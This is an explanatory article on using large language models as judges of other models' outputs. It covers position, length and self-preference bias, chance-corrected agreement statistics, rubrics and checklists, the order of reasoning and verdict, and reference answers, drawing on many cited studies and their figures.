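# Trusting LLM judges: prompting strategies and chains of model calls

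## What an LLM judge is and what it means to trust one

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) together with a prompt for evaluating an output, which usually comes from another language model. The output may be an answer to a question, a summary of an article or the record of an AI agent's work. Developers use LLM judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and older automatic measures are crude. The best known of these measures, BLEU and ROUGE, count the words a text shares with a pre-written answer, so they need such an answer for every task and give lower scores to good texts that use different words.

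Formally, a judge is a function. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Generation to Judgment*, write it as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ): the judge J takes one or more candidate outputs C and returns a result R, which may be a score, a ranking or a choice. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, add the context to the inputs, meaning the instructions, the question and any earlier conversation. Their definition also treats the model as a probability distribution over texts, from which each call draws one. The same input can therefore produce different verdicts on different days. A minimal prompt might read:

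> Below are a news article and a summary of it. Does the article support every claim in the summary? Answer Yes or No.

Here the summary is the judged output, the article and the instructions are its context, and the verdict is a single word.

In pointwise judging, the judge evaluates one output by itself. Its verdict can be a number, commonly from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 10. In pairwise judging, the judge sees two outputs and chooses the better one, often with a tie as a third option. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the trade-off between the two methods. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of systems, so comparing every pair takes 15 pairings per question for six models and 190 for twenty. Pointwise judging needs only one call per output, but it can miss small differences, and absolute scores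 are likely to shift more than pairwise choices when the judge model changes.

The most visible use of the verdicts is in benchmarks, where many models answer a fixed set of questions and the judge's scores rank them. Verdicts also filter data. To assemble test items on factual accuracy, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) had two language models label each answer independently, and assigned a label only where both agreed. A third use is as a reward in training, where an algorithm adjusts a model towards outputs that score well. Developers often train a separate reward model for this, which outputs a single number, but *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) points out that an LLM judge can do the same job, and can also select the best of several candidate answers before a user sees any of them. A wrong verdict in a benchmark may rank a model one place too high,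 while in training the model learns to produce more of whatever the judge wrongly rewarded.

### Origins in 2023

The method took its present shape in the first half of 2023. *G-Eval* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023), first posted that March, gave GPT-4 a description of the task, a short definition of one quality such as coherence, and a form to fill in with a score from 1 to 5. The paper compared GPT-4's scores for news summaries with human ratings using Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores agree on the order of items (1 for identical order, 0 for no relation). The correlation averaged 0.514 over four qualities. The ROUGE measures, which count overlapping words, reached about 0.2 at best, and UniEval, the best existing tool, which was built on a smaller neural network, reached 0.474. GPT-4's gain was therefore large over ROUGE but fairly modest over UniEval.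 GPT-4 also gave higher average scores to summaries by its predecessor GPT-3.5 than to human-written ones, even when human raters had preferred the human text.

In June, Zheng and colleagues published the paper that gave the method its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge". They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories from creative writing to mathematics, collected answers from six models, and asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, to vote on pairs of answers. GPT-4 agreed with the human votes 85% of the time, while the human voters agreed with one another 81% of the time. That comparison did much to make the method respectable, but it leaves out every tie and every case in which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the two answers were swapped. On the first part of the questions, this excludes 484 of the 1,343 comparisons between GPT-4 and a person, and those were probably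 the closest calls. When all of them are counted, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time and people agreed with each other 63% of the time. Agreement also increased with the difference in quality between the two models, from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones.

GPT-4 has had many successors since both papers were published, so these figures are no guide to how well a current judge performs. People still often quote a single agreement percentage, as these papers did.

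### Three meanings of trust

Trusting an LLM judge can mean relying on its agreement with people, its stability when the same call is repeated, or its freedom from systematic error. A judge can have any one of these without the others. Gu and colleagues use "reliability" to cover consistency, robustness and alignment with human judgment, which is convenient in a definition but less useful for measurement. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) instead uses separate statistics for repeated scores, the effect of answer order, and agreement between judges.

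A judge's agreement is usually measured against human labels, which are verdicts given by people. If two people agree on 81% of cases, no judge can match both of them on the other 19%. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for legal reasoning in German law, therefore also measures how reliable a single human grader is and treats the result as the ceiling for any judge.

On hard questions, people may also be wrong. Tan and colleagues argue that crowd workers under time pressure tend to favour an answer that is longer or sounds more plausible, so they built JudgeBench to test judges on correctness instead. It contains 350 pairs of answers to difficult questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. In each pair, one answer is objectively correct and the other is subtly wrong. RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, has 1,865 prompts in six domains. For most of them, a judge or reward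 model must find the one right answer among four, so guessing scores 25%.

When a judge scores the same essay ten times, its error has two parts. Random error changes from call to call, making one score a little high and the next a little low, and it averages out over many calls. Systematic error recurs in every call. If the judge marks every essay about two points too low, the average of the ten scores will also be about two points too low. Repeating the call neither removes this error nor reveals it, because scores can be stable and still all be wrong by about the same amount.

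Correlation with human scores won't reveal that a judge is uniformly strict either, because such a judge still puts the essays in the right order. *BenGER* points out that it can correlate highly with human graders even when its scores are far from theirs. A constant offset is harmless for ranking models, but when there is a pass mark, a judge that scores two points too low fails every candidate who should have passed by less than two points.

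Most systematic errors in LLM judges favour some outputs over others. Three recur throughout the literature.

- Position bias is a tendency to prefer an output because of where it stands in the prompt. In one example from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan and chose the first as the more detailed. With the order reversed, it chose the other answer, now in first place, again as the more detailed.
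- Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a tendency to prefer longer outputs whether or not they are better. The same researchers took 23 answers that contained a list and padded each with a reworded copy of its own items. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 failed to mark down the padding in 21 of the 23 cases, GPT-4 in two.
- Self-preference is a tendency to favour the judge's own outputs or those of similar models. Zheng and colleagues suspected it in 2023 but had too little data to establish it.

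All three can distort a comparison between models without making the judge any less repeatable.

### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement has a weakness that has nothing to do with language models. Two raters who toss coins will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, which the statistician Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts this. *Meta-Evaluation of Translation Evaluation Methods* (2016) describes it as the proportion of agreement that remains after the removal of chance agreement:

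κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at their usual rates without looking at the items. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

A judge and a person might label each output "good" or "bad" and agree on 85% of them. If both use each label half the time, they would agree by chance on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 of the cases, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. If most outputs are good and both raters answer "good" 80% of the time, chance agreement rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Kappa then falls to (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.53, even though the raters still agree on 85% of cases.

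When nearly all labels are the same, kappa can be low even though agreement is high, which many people find perverse. Suppose a person calls all of 50 outputs "good" and a judge calls 49 of them "good". They agree on 98% of the cases, but chance agreement is also 98%, so kappa is zero. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for this reason. Its validation sets are skewed by design, and one of them has 98% raw agreement on 50 items. It instead uses PABAK and Gwet's AC1, whose estimates of chance agreement do not rise in the same way as labels become more skewed. That choice is defensible, but a kappa of zero is still informative. A judge that always answered "good" would have done just as well on those 50 cases, so they cannot show that the judge can recognise a bad output.

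### Twenty-one judges compared

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) report the largest test of all three kinds of trust at once. They collected about 541,000 judgments in March and April 2026 by running 21 models from nine providers as judges on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and the original RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with one preferred answer in each. On MT-Bench, every judge's kappa was 33 to 41 percentage points below its raw agreement. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with the human labels 84.9% of the time and had a kappa of 0.51.

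Chance agreement can hardly explain all of this gap, although Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. Their raw figure excludes items that people labelled as ties, as was the practice in 2023, but their kappa apparently includes them. If chance agreement among three labels (first, second, tie) is about one third, as they assume, a kappa of 0.51 corresponds to raw agreement of roughly 67% on the full set. About half of Gemini's gap would then come from including ties, and the other half from correcting for chance. This 67% is also very close to the 66% that GPT-4 reached in 2023 with ties counted.

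RewardBench can be used to check this reading because it has two labels and no human ties. Claude Opus 4.6 matched 94.3% of its labels. With balanced labels, the formula predicts a kappa of 0.886. The measured kappa was 0.879, only about six points below the raw agreement. Balanced labels lower chance agreement, as the worked example above shows, so the paper is wrong to explain the wider gap on MT-Bench by saying they raise it. The practical advice still holds, and 85% agreement on MT-Bench means the judge is moderately good at reproducing human preferences, including ties.

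The results on stability are less open to dispute. The researchers repeated each judgment three to five times, at the setting that makes a model's output most predictable, and measured how often each judge agreed with itself. They also presented every pair in both orders. An unbiased judge should then choose the first position half the time, so they measured position bias as the distance from one half. Four of the judges show that a judge can do well on one of these measures and poorly on the other.

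| Judge | Agreement with itself (1 = perfect) | Position bias (0 = none) | Verdicts that change with the order | Kappa on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 19% | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12% | 0.58 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18% | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 4% | 0.88 |

The first three columns of figures are for MT-Bench. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, was the most repeatable judge in the study and also the most biased by position, with one of the two positions winning about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same combination to a lesser degree. Anyone who checked these judges only by rerunning them would have found them excellent and missed the bias.

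MiniMax M2.7 changed its verdict with the order of the answers almost as often as Qwen did, but its changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out. It was among the least repeatable judges, and less repeatable than Qwen, yet it did far better than Qwen on JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is correct.

The results also depended on the benchmark. Kappas ranged from 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench and from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench, and Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench. A judge that reproduces people's preferences between chat answers may not be able to spot a wrong proof. Judges have also improved quickly on JudgeBench. In 2024, Tan and colleagues found that GPT-4o was only slightly better than guessing. In the new study it had a kappa of 0.31, compared with 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6.

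Length bias looked negligible, with the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict below 0.011 for every judge. The 2023 test with padded lists held the content fixed and added only words, so the two results are not directly comparable. Norman and colleagues warn against generalising beyond the single pairwise prompt they used. They also switched off or restricted the models' built-in reasoning where they could, to keep the comparison fair and the verdicts short. Judges that reason at length before they answer might give different results on every measure.

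### Changing the prompt and changing the call stack

Someone who wants a better judge without retraining the model can change the prompt or use a call stack. Changing the prompt still leaves a single call, but gives the judge different context, such as a rubric (a set of stated criteria), a request for reasons before the verdict, a reference answer for comparison, or a different scale. A call stack is an arrangement of several model calls in which later calls use, combine or check the results of earlier ones. It can be as simple as asking the same judge five times and averaging the results, or it can involve a panel of different models, a second model that reviews the first one's reasoning, or a rule that passes doubtful cases to a stronger model.

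Surveys do not always make this distinction. Li and colleagues' list of six "prompting strategies" includes rubrics and worked examples, which change what a judge receives, but also collaboration between several models and asking twice with the answers in reverse order, which change the number of calls. The distinction matters because the two kinds of change affect different errors. A new prompt can shift a systematic error in either direction by changing what the judge attends to. Repeating an unchanged call can reduce only random error, and calling another model helps with systematic error only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first model's.

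Some methods combine a prompting strategy with a chain of model calls. In the reference-guided judge of Zheng and colleagues, the model first solves the problem without seeing the candidate answers. Its solution then goes into the judge's prompt as the reference answer for a second call. The reference improves the second prompt if the model solved the problem correctly.

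## Criteria, rubrics and checklists in the prompt

A prompt that asks only "How good is this report, from 1 to 5?" leaves the judge to decide what "good" means, and different judges decide differently. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on a security task in which an AI agent inspects an invented company's cloud accounts and writes a short report on the weaknesses it finds. The researchers had planted the weaknesses, so they knew which reports were correct. Three Claude models scored the reports from 1 to 5 for groundedness, completeness and actionability, and a report needed a 5 to pass. Haiku 5.5 passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 5.5 passed 56.2% and Opus 5.5 passed 79.2%.

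All three models were too lenient when given a bare pass-or-fail question about whether a report was correct, with no mention of completeness. They passed every correct report, but also 75% to 100% of the reports that left out a planted weakness.

When the prompt lists the criteria, the judge no longer has to choose them and only decides whether a report meets each one. When the researchers replaced the open question with six yes/no questions about each company, all three models passed at least 95.8% of the correct reports, and Sonnet also caught every flawed one.

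### From one sentence to a checklist

The simplest rubric is one sentence added to the prompt, such as "Fail any report that leaves out a real weakness." It covers only one criterion. A graded scale describes the kind of output that deserves each score. *PersonalPlan* (2026), a system for planning programming lessons, uses five-point scales with concrete descriptions for scores of 5, 3 and 1, and treats 2 and 4 as steps in between.

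With a checklist, the judge answers yes/no questions and a program adds up the answers. CheckEval (Lee and colleagues, 2024) breaks broad criteria such as fluency into yes/no questions, and the same list can be used for every summary in a benchmark. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) describes CheckEval's score as the share of questions answered yes. In TICK (Cook and colleagues, 2024), a language model writes a new checklist of two to eight questions for each instruction, so each list fits only one request.

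One of Asgari and colleagues' cases can illustrate all three forms. Storage account A holds payroll files that anyone on the internet can read, and its access log is off. Account B holds website files that are meant to be public. The agent's report describes the payroll exposure and notes that the website files are harmless, but it doesn't mention that account A's log is off, so the correct verdict is a fail.

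With the added sentence above, the judge should fail the report. A graded scale might define 5 as naming every weakness and nothing false, 3 as naming the most serious weakness but omitting another, and 1 as missing the most serious weakness or inventing one. On that scale the report gets a 3, and whether it passes depends on the pass mark. The checklist below shortens the study's six questions and gives them illustrative weights.

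| Question | Weight | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the report identify the payroll files in account A as publicly readable? | 3 | Yes |
| Does it place that exposure on account A and not on another account? | 2 | Yes |
| Does it avoid inventing an exposure? | 2 | Yes |
| Does it treat the public website files as expected? | 1 | Yes |
| Does it avoid unsupported claims about what an attacker could do? | 1 | Yes |
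| Does it mention that the log of account A is off? | 3 | No |

The unweighted score is 5/6, or about 0.83. For a weighted score, each answer aᵢ counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no, and wᵢ is the weight of the question:

score = Σ wᵢaᵢ / Σ wᵢ = (3 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 12 = 0.75

With a pass mark of 0.8, the report passes without weights but fails with them. It also fails under Asgari and colleagues' rule, where a single "no" means failure.

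That strict rule can fail many correct outputs even when no single question looks faulty. If ten questions each wrongly fail 5% of correct outputs, and these errors are independent, only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of correct outputs pass all ten. With one model-written checklist in the study, only 5.6% of correct reports passed. Allowing a single no raised that share to 69.4%, while three rounds of rewording the questions left it unchanged.

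### HealthBench

HealthBench, a test of medical advice that Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025, uses expert criteria. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. Some criteria describe what an answer should contain, and others what it should avoid. GPT-4.1 checks each criterion in a separate call.

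To test this grader, physicians judged whether answers met 34 criteria that recur across many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that they marked the criterion as met in 77% of the 60,896 judgments. A grader that always answered "met" would agree with 77% of these judgments, but it would score only about 0.44 on macro F1, the measure HealthBench uses. F1 measures how well a grader identifies the cases with a given label, counting both false alarms and misses, and macro F1 is the plain average of F1 for "met" and F1 for "not met". GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports 0.707 from repeating the test on a sample of 3,000 answers.

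GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another; both rates ranged from 55% to 75%. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in strictness between individual physicians explained very little of the disagreement. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, but did not change when the medical evidence was uncertain. More complete test conversations might raise agreement a little, though missing context explained only about 3% of the variation.

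The test also leaves out criteria that apply to a single conversation, which make up most of HealthBench's rubric, so the figure of 0.709 does not measure how well GPT-4.1 applies them. They were 85% of the HealthBench criteria that *Does the Citation Matter?* used to grade the AI-written overviews in Google's search results.

Newer models have not clearly done better on the shared criteria. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) had five more recent models grade 799 HealthBench items and took the majority verdict. Macro F1 was 0.619 with HealthBench's grading prompt and about 0.68 with the annotation guideline alone. The models ran at low reasoning settings, so the comparison with 0.709 is rough. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, had English-language graders judge 52 of the original cases. The graders scored between 0.667 and 0.674 against the physicians, who scored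 0.728 against one another.

Some of the remaining disagreement may come from criteria that an output only partly meets. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three model judges agreed with experts 89% to 98% of the time when the experts considered a criterion violated, but only 22% to 49% of the time when they considered it satisfied. Adding a middle label for partial credit did not help in *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark that uses 2,593 criteria to evaluate research agents. Macro F1 between people and judges was 0.72 to 0.76 with two labels and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. Some of that drop is expected because random guessing scores about 0.33 with three equally common labels, compared with 0.50 with two.

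### Rubrics written by people and by models

Few developers can hire 262 physicians to write rubrics, so many have a model write them. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much worse judges perform with their own rubrics than with human-written ones. The benchmark has 1,147 difficult pairs of answers, including many in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted. For each instruction, people wrote two to ten yes/no criteria without seeing the answers. Judges then chose the better answer with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, or with the human one.

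| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Without a rubric, two of these judges scored below the 50% expected from guessing because so many of the pairs were misleading. Using rubrics they wrote themselves raised the judges' scores by 2 to 19 points, and using the human rubric added another 22 to 28. CheckEval and TICK reached 81% and 83% when Gemini 3 Flash applied them with human criteria. They reached 54% and 50% when DeepSeek-v3.2 used its own criteria, although the change of model accounts for some of that difference.

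The generated rubrics were often long but left out much of what people considered essential. Five generation methods, including CheckEval and TICK, recovered only 26% to 54% of the human criteria. Generating more rubrics did not close the gap. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75% with just two randomly chosen human criteria per instruction, compared with 58% with its own full rubric. In one case, a user asked what the savings on 120000 would be over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to ask for the rate, but the model's rubric checked the calculation, so the judge preferred an answer that assumed 3%.

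Even with the human rubrics, the best judges got about 15% of the verdicts wrong. Sometimes a judge noted that an answer failed a required criterion and chose it anyway for its better explanation.

RubricBench probably overstates the gap for ordinary outputs, since its pairs are unusually hard. The human rubrics also have an advantage because people supplied the correct verdicts too. Furuhashi and colleagues found that checklists written by GPT-4o helped somewhat. On 885 pairs of answers, six of eight judge models did worst without a checklist. The benefit was less consistent when the judges scored single answers from 1 to 5, and no method of writing the checklist was consistently best.

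Model-written criteria can also be too strict. In the security task, a Sonnet judge passed 96% of correct reports with the hand-written questions but only 4% with twelve questions that Opus wrote. Most of the wrongful failures came from questions that required something outside the task, such as a recommendation to switch off public access. The comparison somewhat favors the hand-written questions, because their author knew which weaknesses the researchers had planted. When the researchers added more weaknesses to the inventories, the hand-written questions caught none of the reports that omitted the new ones.

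Excessive strictness is easy to miss when most test outputs are bad. Another checklist written by Opus passed only 5.6% of correct reports and caught 98.6% of flawed ones. Its accuracy would be 89% on a set where 90% of reports are flawed, and 52% on a balanced set. Asgari and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the two rates separately.

### A judge that writes its own rubric

A person's rubric can give the judge information that it lacks. A model that both writes and applies the rubric doesn't get that information, and it is likely to overlook the same things in both roles. It also doesn't find the gap by testing its own work. In one of Asgari and colleagues' experiments, a model wrote test reports together with the verdicts they should receive, and a judge graded them with the model's rubric. The verdicts matched on at least 71 of 72 reports in every round because the model had written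 the reports to the same mistaken standard as the rubric. On the real test set, the rubric still failed 94% of the correct reports.

Asking a model to review a rubric for gaps and ambiguities made a good rubric worse. The hand-written rubric initially passed 97.2% of correct reports. After four rounds of review by Opus, it passed 5.6% in one run and 11.1% in another, largely because Opus had added questions that required reports to give advice on repairs. A second rubric, which Opus had revised after seeing 36 labelled reports, included a question about whether the report mentioned all other real weaknesses. During its later reviews, Opus deleted that question in nearly every case, describing it in one case as "vague". The share of unforeseen omissions that the rubric caught then fell from 100% to 25% in one run and 8% in the other.

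The 36 labels were far more useful than the reviews. They raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6% to more than 80%, with no drop in the number of flawed reports caught. All the judges and reviewers in this study were Claude models, so models from other developers might add or delete different things.

Agreement between several judges does not show that a rubric is right either. Han and Kim had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the criteria on which five judges disagreed most. The judges then agreed more with one another on news summaries, as measured by Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works for more than two raters. Alpha rose by 0.069, but the judges' agreement with expert ratings did not detectably change.

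### Criteria drift

People also struggle to write a complete rubric in advance. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine developers use EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria and asks its user to grade outputs as good or bad. Most worked on a task in which a model picks out up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets. The developers needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out some of those criteria only while grading, which the paper calls criteria drift.

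Some developers wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new kind of mistake, while others reinterpreted an existing one. Two of them first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but later wanted only most of the items to be proper nouns. Another was unsure whether the model should be allowed to list "Nike" when the tweet contained only the hashtag #Nike, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

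A rubric fixed before anyone has read the outputs will therefore probably miss unexpected faults. But if the rubric keeps changing, two models graded a week apart may be held to different standards. The proper-noun example also suggests that people may relax a standard to suit what the model produces. To avoid this influence, RubricBench's annotators wrote their criteria without seeing the answers.

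A reasonable compromise is to draft the rubric, grade a sample of outputs, revise the rubric and then freeze it. The developer should regrade the sample with the final version and test it on outputs not used in the revision. A new model or a changed prompt may produce new kinds of mistakes, which is a reason to repeat the process. Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely, but their sessions of up to 40 minutes with nine people cannot show that they never do.

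### Where checklists fail

*The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026), which studies rubrics for legal work, treats missing criteria as a separate source of error, since even a perfect judge cannot apply a criterion that its rubric lacks. But adding questions to a checklist can make a judge reject more good answers. Asgari and colleagues also tested Sonnet on RAGTruth, a set of answers that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful to their sources. When the checklist grew from three questions to ten, the share of faithful answers that passed fell from 77.5% to 41.2%, while the share of unfaithful answers caught rose only from 92.5% to 95.0%.

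Overlapping questions count the same mistake twice. In the storage example, a report that places the payroll files on account B fails both of the first two questions and loses 5 of the 12 points for one error. To find such overlaps, Asgari and colleagues divide the responsibility for each failed output equally among the questions it failed. This share is the question's Shapley value, a game-theory measure of how much each member contributes to a group's result. If a bad output fails only one question, deleting that question would let the output pass. A question may be redundant if other questions catch everything it catches. The method needs labelled outputs, and a question about a rare flaw gets no credit if that flaw is absent from the sample.

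Some qualities do not break into parts. An essay can be relevant, grammatical and well organised and still be dull. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) examined 24 model-written and six student essays in Korean that three readers had scored on a 100-point rubric. It warns that a higher total for the models can reflect a narrow set of formal criteria instead of better writing. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) found that splitting a judgment into simpler ones does not reliably bring a judge closer to people in essay scoring and instruction following.

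A developer can instead keep the criteria and ask for one overall verdict. When Asgari and colleagues put the ten RAGTruth questions into a single paragraph, the share of faithful answers that passed rose from 41% to 75%, because one doubtful inference no longer made the whole answer fail. The same change made almost no difference on the security reports.

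## Asking the judge for reasons, reference answers and examples

A rubric tells the judge what to look for. A prompt can also make the judge explain its verdict, give it a correct answer to compare with, or show it outputs that someone has already scored.

### Reasons before or after the verdict

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. An explanation can therefore affect the verdict only if the prompt has the judge write it first. A sound observation in the explanation can then improve the verdict, and a mistaken one can make it worse.

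Whether a judge gives its reasons before or after the score can change the score considerably. In *LLM as a Scorer* (2024), GPT-4 rated 25 sets of dialogues with faults such as repetition and contradiction. Its mean score was 5.34 when it gave its reasons first and 3.26 when it gave the score first, although the reasons were similar. These averages do not show which order produces scores closer to those of human raters.

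In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026), GPT-4.1 compared two models' answers to 500 coding and mathematics prompts from the Arena-Hard benchmark, seeing each pair in both orders. One version of the judge's instructions asked for reasoning before the verdict, and the other asked for the verdict alone. Removing the reasoning raised the share of ties from 18.5% to 43.5%, but reversed the winner on only 4% of the prompts. When the judge gave reasoning, rerunning it changed the outcome on 21.2% of the prompts, compared with 5.6% when it gave only a verdict. Reasoning can therefore add random error. The written reasoning varies from run to run, even at the most predictable setting, and this variation probably carries over into the verdict.

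The label-only prompt also dropped an instruction for the judge to write its own answer and look for mistakes, so reasoning wasn't the only difference between the two prompts. A second pair of prompts, which put accuracy first and never asked the judge for its own answer, makes a cleaner comparison. The pattern was the same, with 19.3% of outcomes changing on a rerun with reasoning and 2.0% without. Yorke had no correct labels to check against, so the extra winners that reasoning produced may or may not reflect real differences between the answers.

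Small judges can do worse when they give their reasons before the verdict. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B check medical and scientific answers against one criterion at a time. The study had no human labels, so it measured accuracy as agreement with the majority of three larger models. In five of eight settings, the judges were most accurate when they gave the verdict first and the critique afterwards. This order also made them more lenient, so they recognised more of the satisfied criteria but missed more of the violated ones. When the researchers used the verdicts as a training reward, verdict-first judging produced the best model in 12 of 16 comparisons, with the clearest advantage for Qwen2.5-3B. They suggest that a weak judge writes a faulty critique and then follows it.

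*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), by contrast, found that most judges' verdicts were less consistent with one another when the judges had to answer without explaining first. It checked, for example, whether the answer with the higher score also won the direct comparison. On the harder comparisons, Qwen3-30B did 52% worse, while DeepSeek-V3 did as well or better. This is compatible with Yorke's result, because a judge can give the same verdicts each time it is asked even if those verdicts contradict one another.

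### Models trained to reason

An ordinary model reasons in writing only if the prompt asks it to, but developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before writing their visible output. If a prompt asks a reasoning model for only a verdict, the model still reasons first but leaves out the explanation. This may be why the order of verdict and critique mattered less for GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, than for Qwen2.5-3B.

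*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tested the same Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, using the original RewardBench. The models had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. They judged more accurately with reasoning on, and better prompts did not close the gap when it was off. Prompts that ask for reasoning tend to help large models but often fail to help small ones, so small judges seem to gain something from training that prompts cannot provide.

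*Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) extended the comparison to models of up to 8 billion parameters and added JudgeBench and RewardBench 2. The larger models had less to gain from reasoning because they were already more accurate with it off. The additional tokens also made judging slower and more expensive. Both studies cover only small models from one family. Claude Opus 4.6 did very well on JudgeBench even though Norman and colleagues restricted built-in reasoning wherever they could, so a strong judge may not need much of it.

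### Grading mathematics in 2023

The best-known experiment on reasoning and reference answers is now mainly of historical interest. Zheng and colleagues took ten math questions from MT-Bench, each with answers from two weak models, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B. GPT-4 judged every pair in both orders, which gave 20 verdicts for each judging prompt. A verdict counted as a failure if GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct.

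| Prompt | What GPT-4 did before its verdict | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Compared the two answers and explained briefly | 14 of 20 |
| Reasoning | Solved the problem with both answers in view, then compared | 6 of 20 |
| Reference | Solved the problem in a separate call without seeing the answers, then compared them with its solution | 3 of 20 |

The plain prompt already asked for an explanation before the verdict, so the improvement came from solving the problem rather than from giving reasons first.

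In one case, a customer bought five novels at $20, three history books at $30 and two philosophy books at $45. The total is $280, but the two answers were $115 and $295. GPT-4 wrote the correct subtotals of $100, $90 and $90, added them up to $295, and declared the second answer correct. It found the right total when given the question alone. Even with the reasoning prompt, GPT-4 often repeated a mistake from the answers it was judging, so the researchers moved the solution to a separate call. The separate call may not have helped, since the difference between six failures and three on ten questions could easily be chance.

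Current models rarely get such sums wrong, but grading a student's written work is still difficult for them. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compared model judges with expert graders on real students' solutions. No judge matched the expert's mark exactly on more than 38% of them. Qwen 3.5 Plus was off by two points or more on 26.3% of the solutions, Gemini 3 Pro on 28.7% and GPT-5.2 on 41.1%. The worst disagreements were most often about how serious a mistake was. After a calculation error, a judge often gave partial credit where the human grader followed the rubric strictly and gave none. A reference solution would not settle such cases by itself, because it does not specify how many marks to deduct for a mistake.

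### When the judge cannot answer the question

The Business and Finance Fundamentals Benchmark (BFF-Bench), published in 2025, was used to directly test what happens when a judge writes itself a wrong reference answer. It has 80 two-part conversations, or 160 questions, with reference answers written by human experts. The researchers added questions from MT-Bench after correcting its faulty reference answers. People then labelled 1,200 model answers as correct or incorrect.

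Five models judged the answers with no reference, with a reference they had written themselves, and with a human-written one. The researchers separated the questions each judge had itself answered correctly from those it had got wrong. They tried both pointwise and pairwise judging, and the table gives Cohen's kappa with the human labels for whichever format produced higher agreement overall.

| Judge | Question it got right: no reference | Own reference | Human reference | Question it got wrong: no reference | Own reference | Human reference |
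|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

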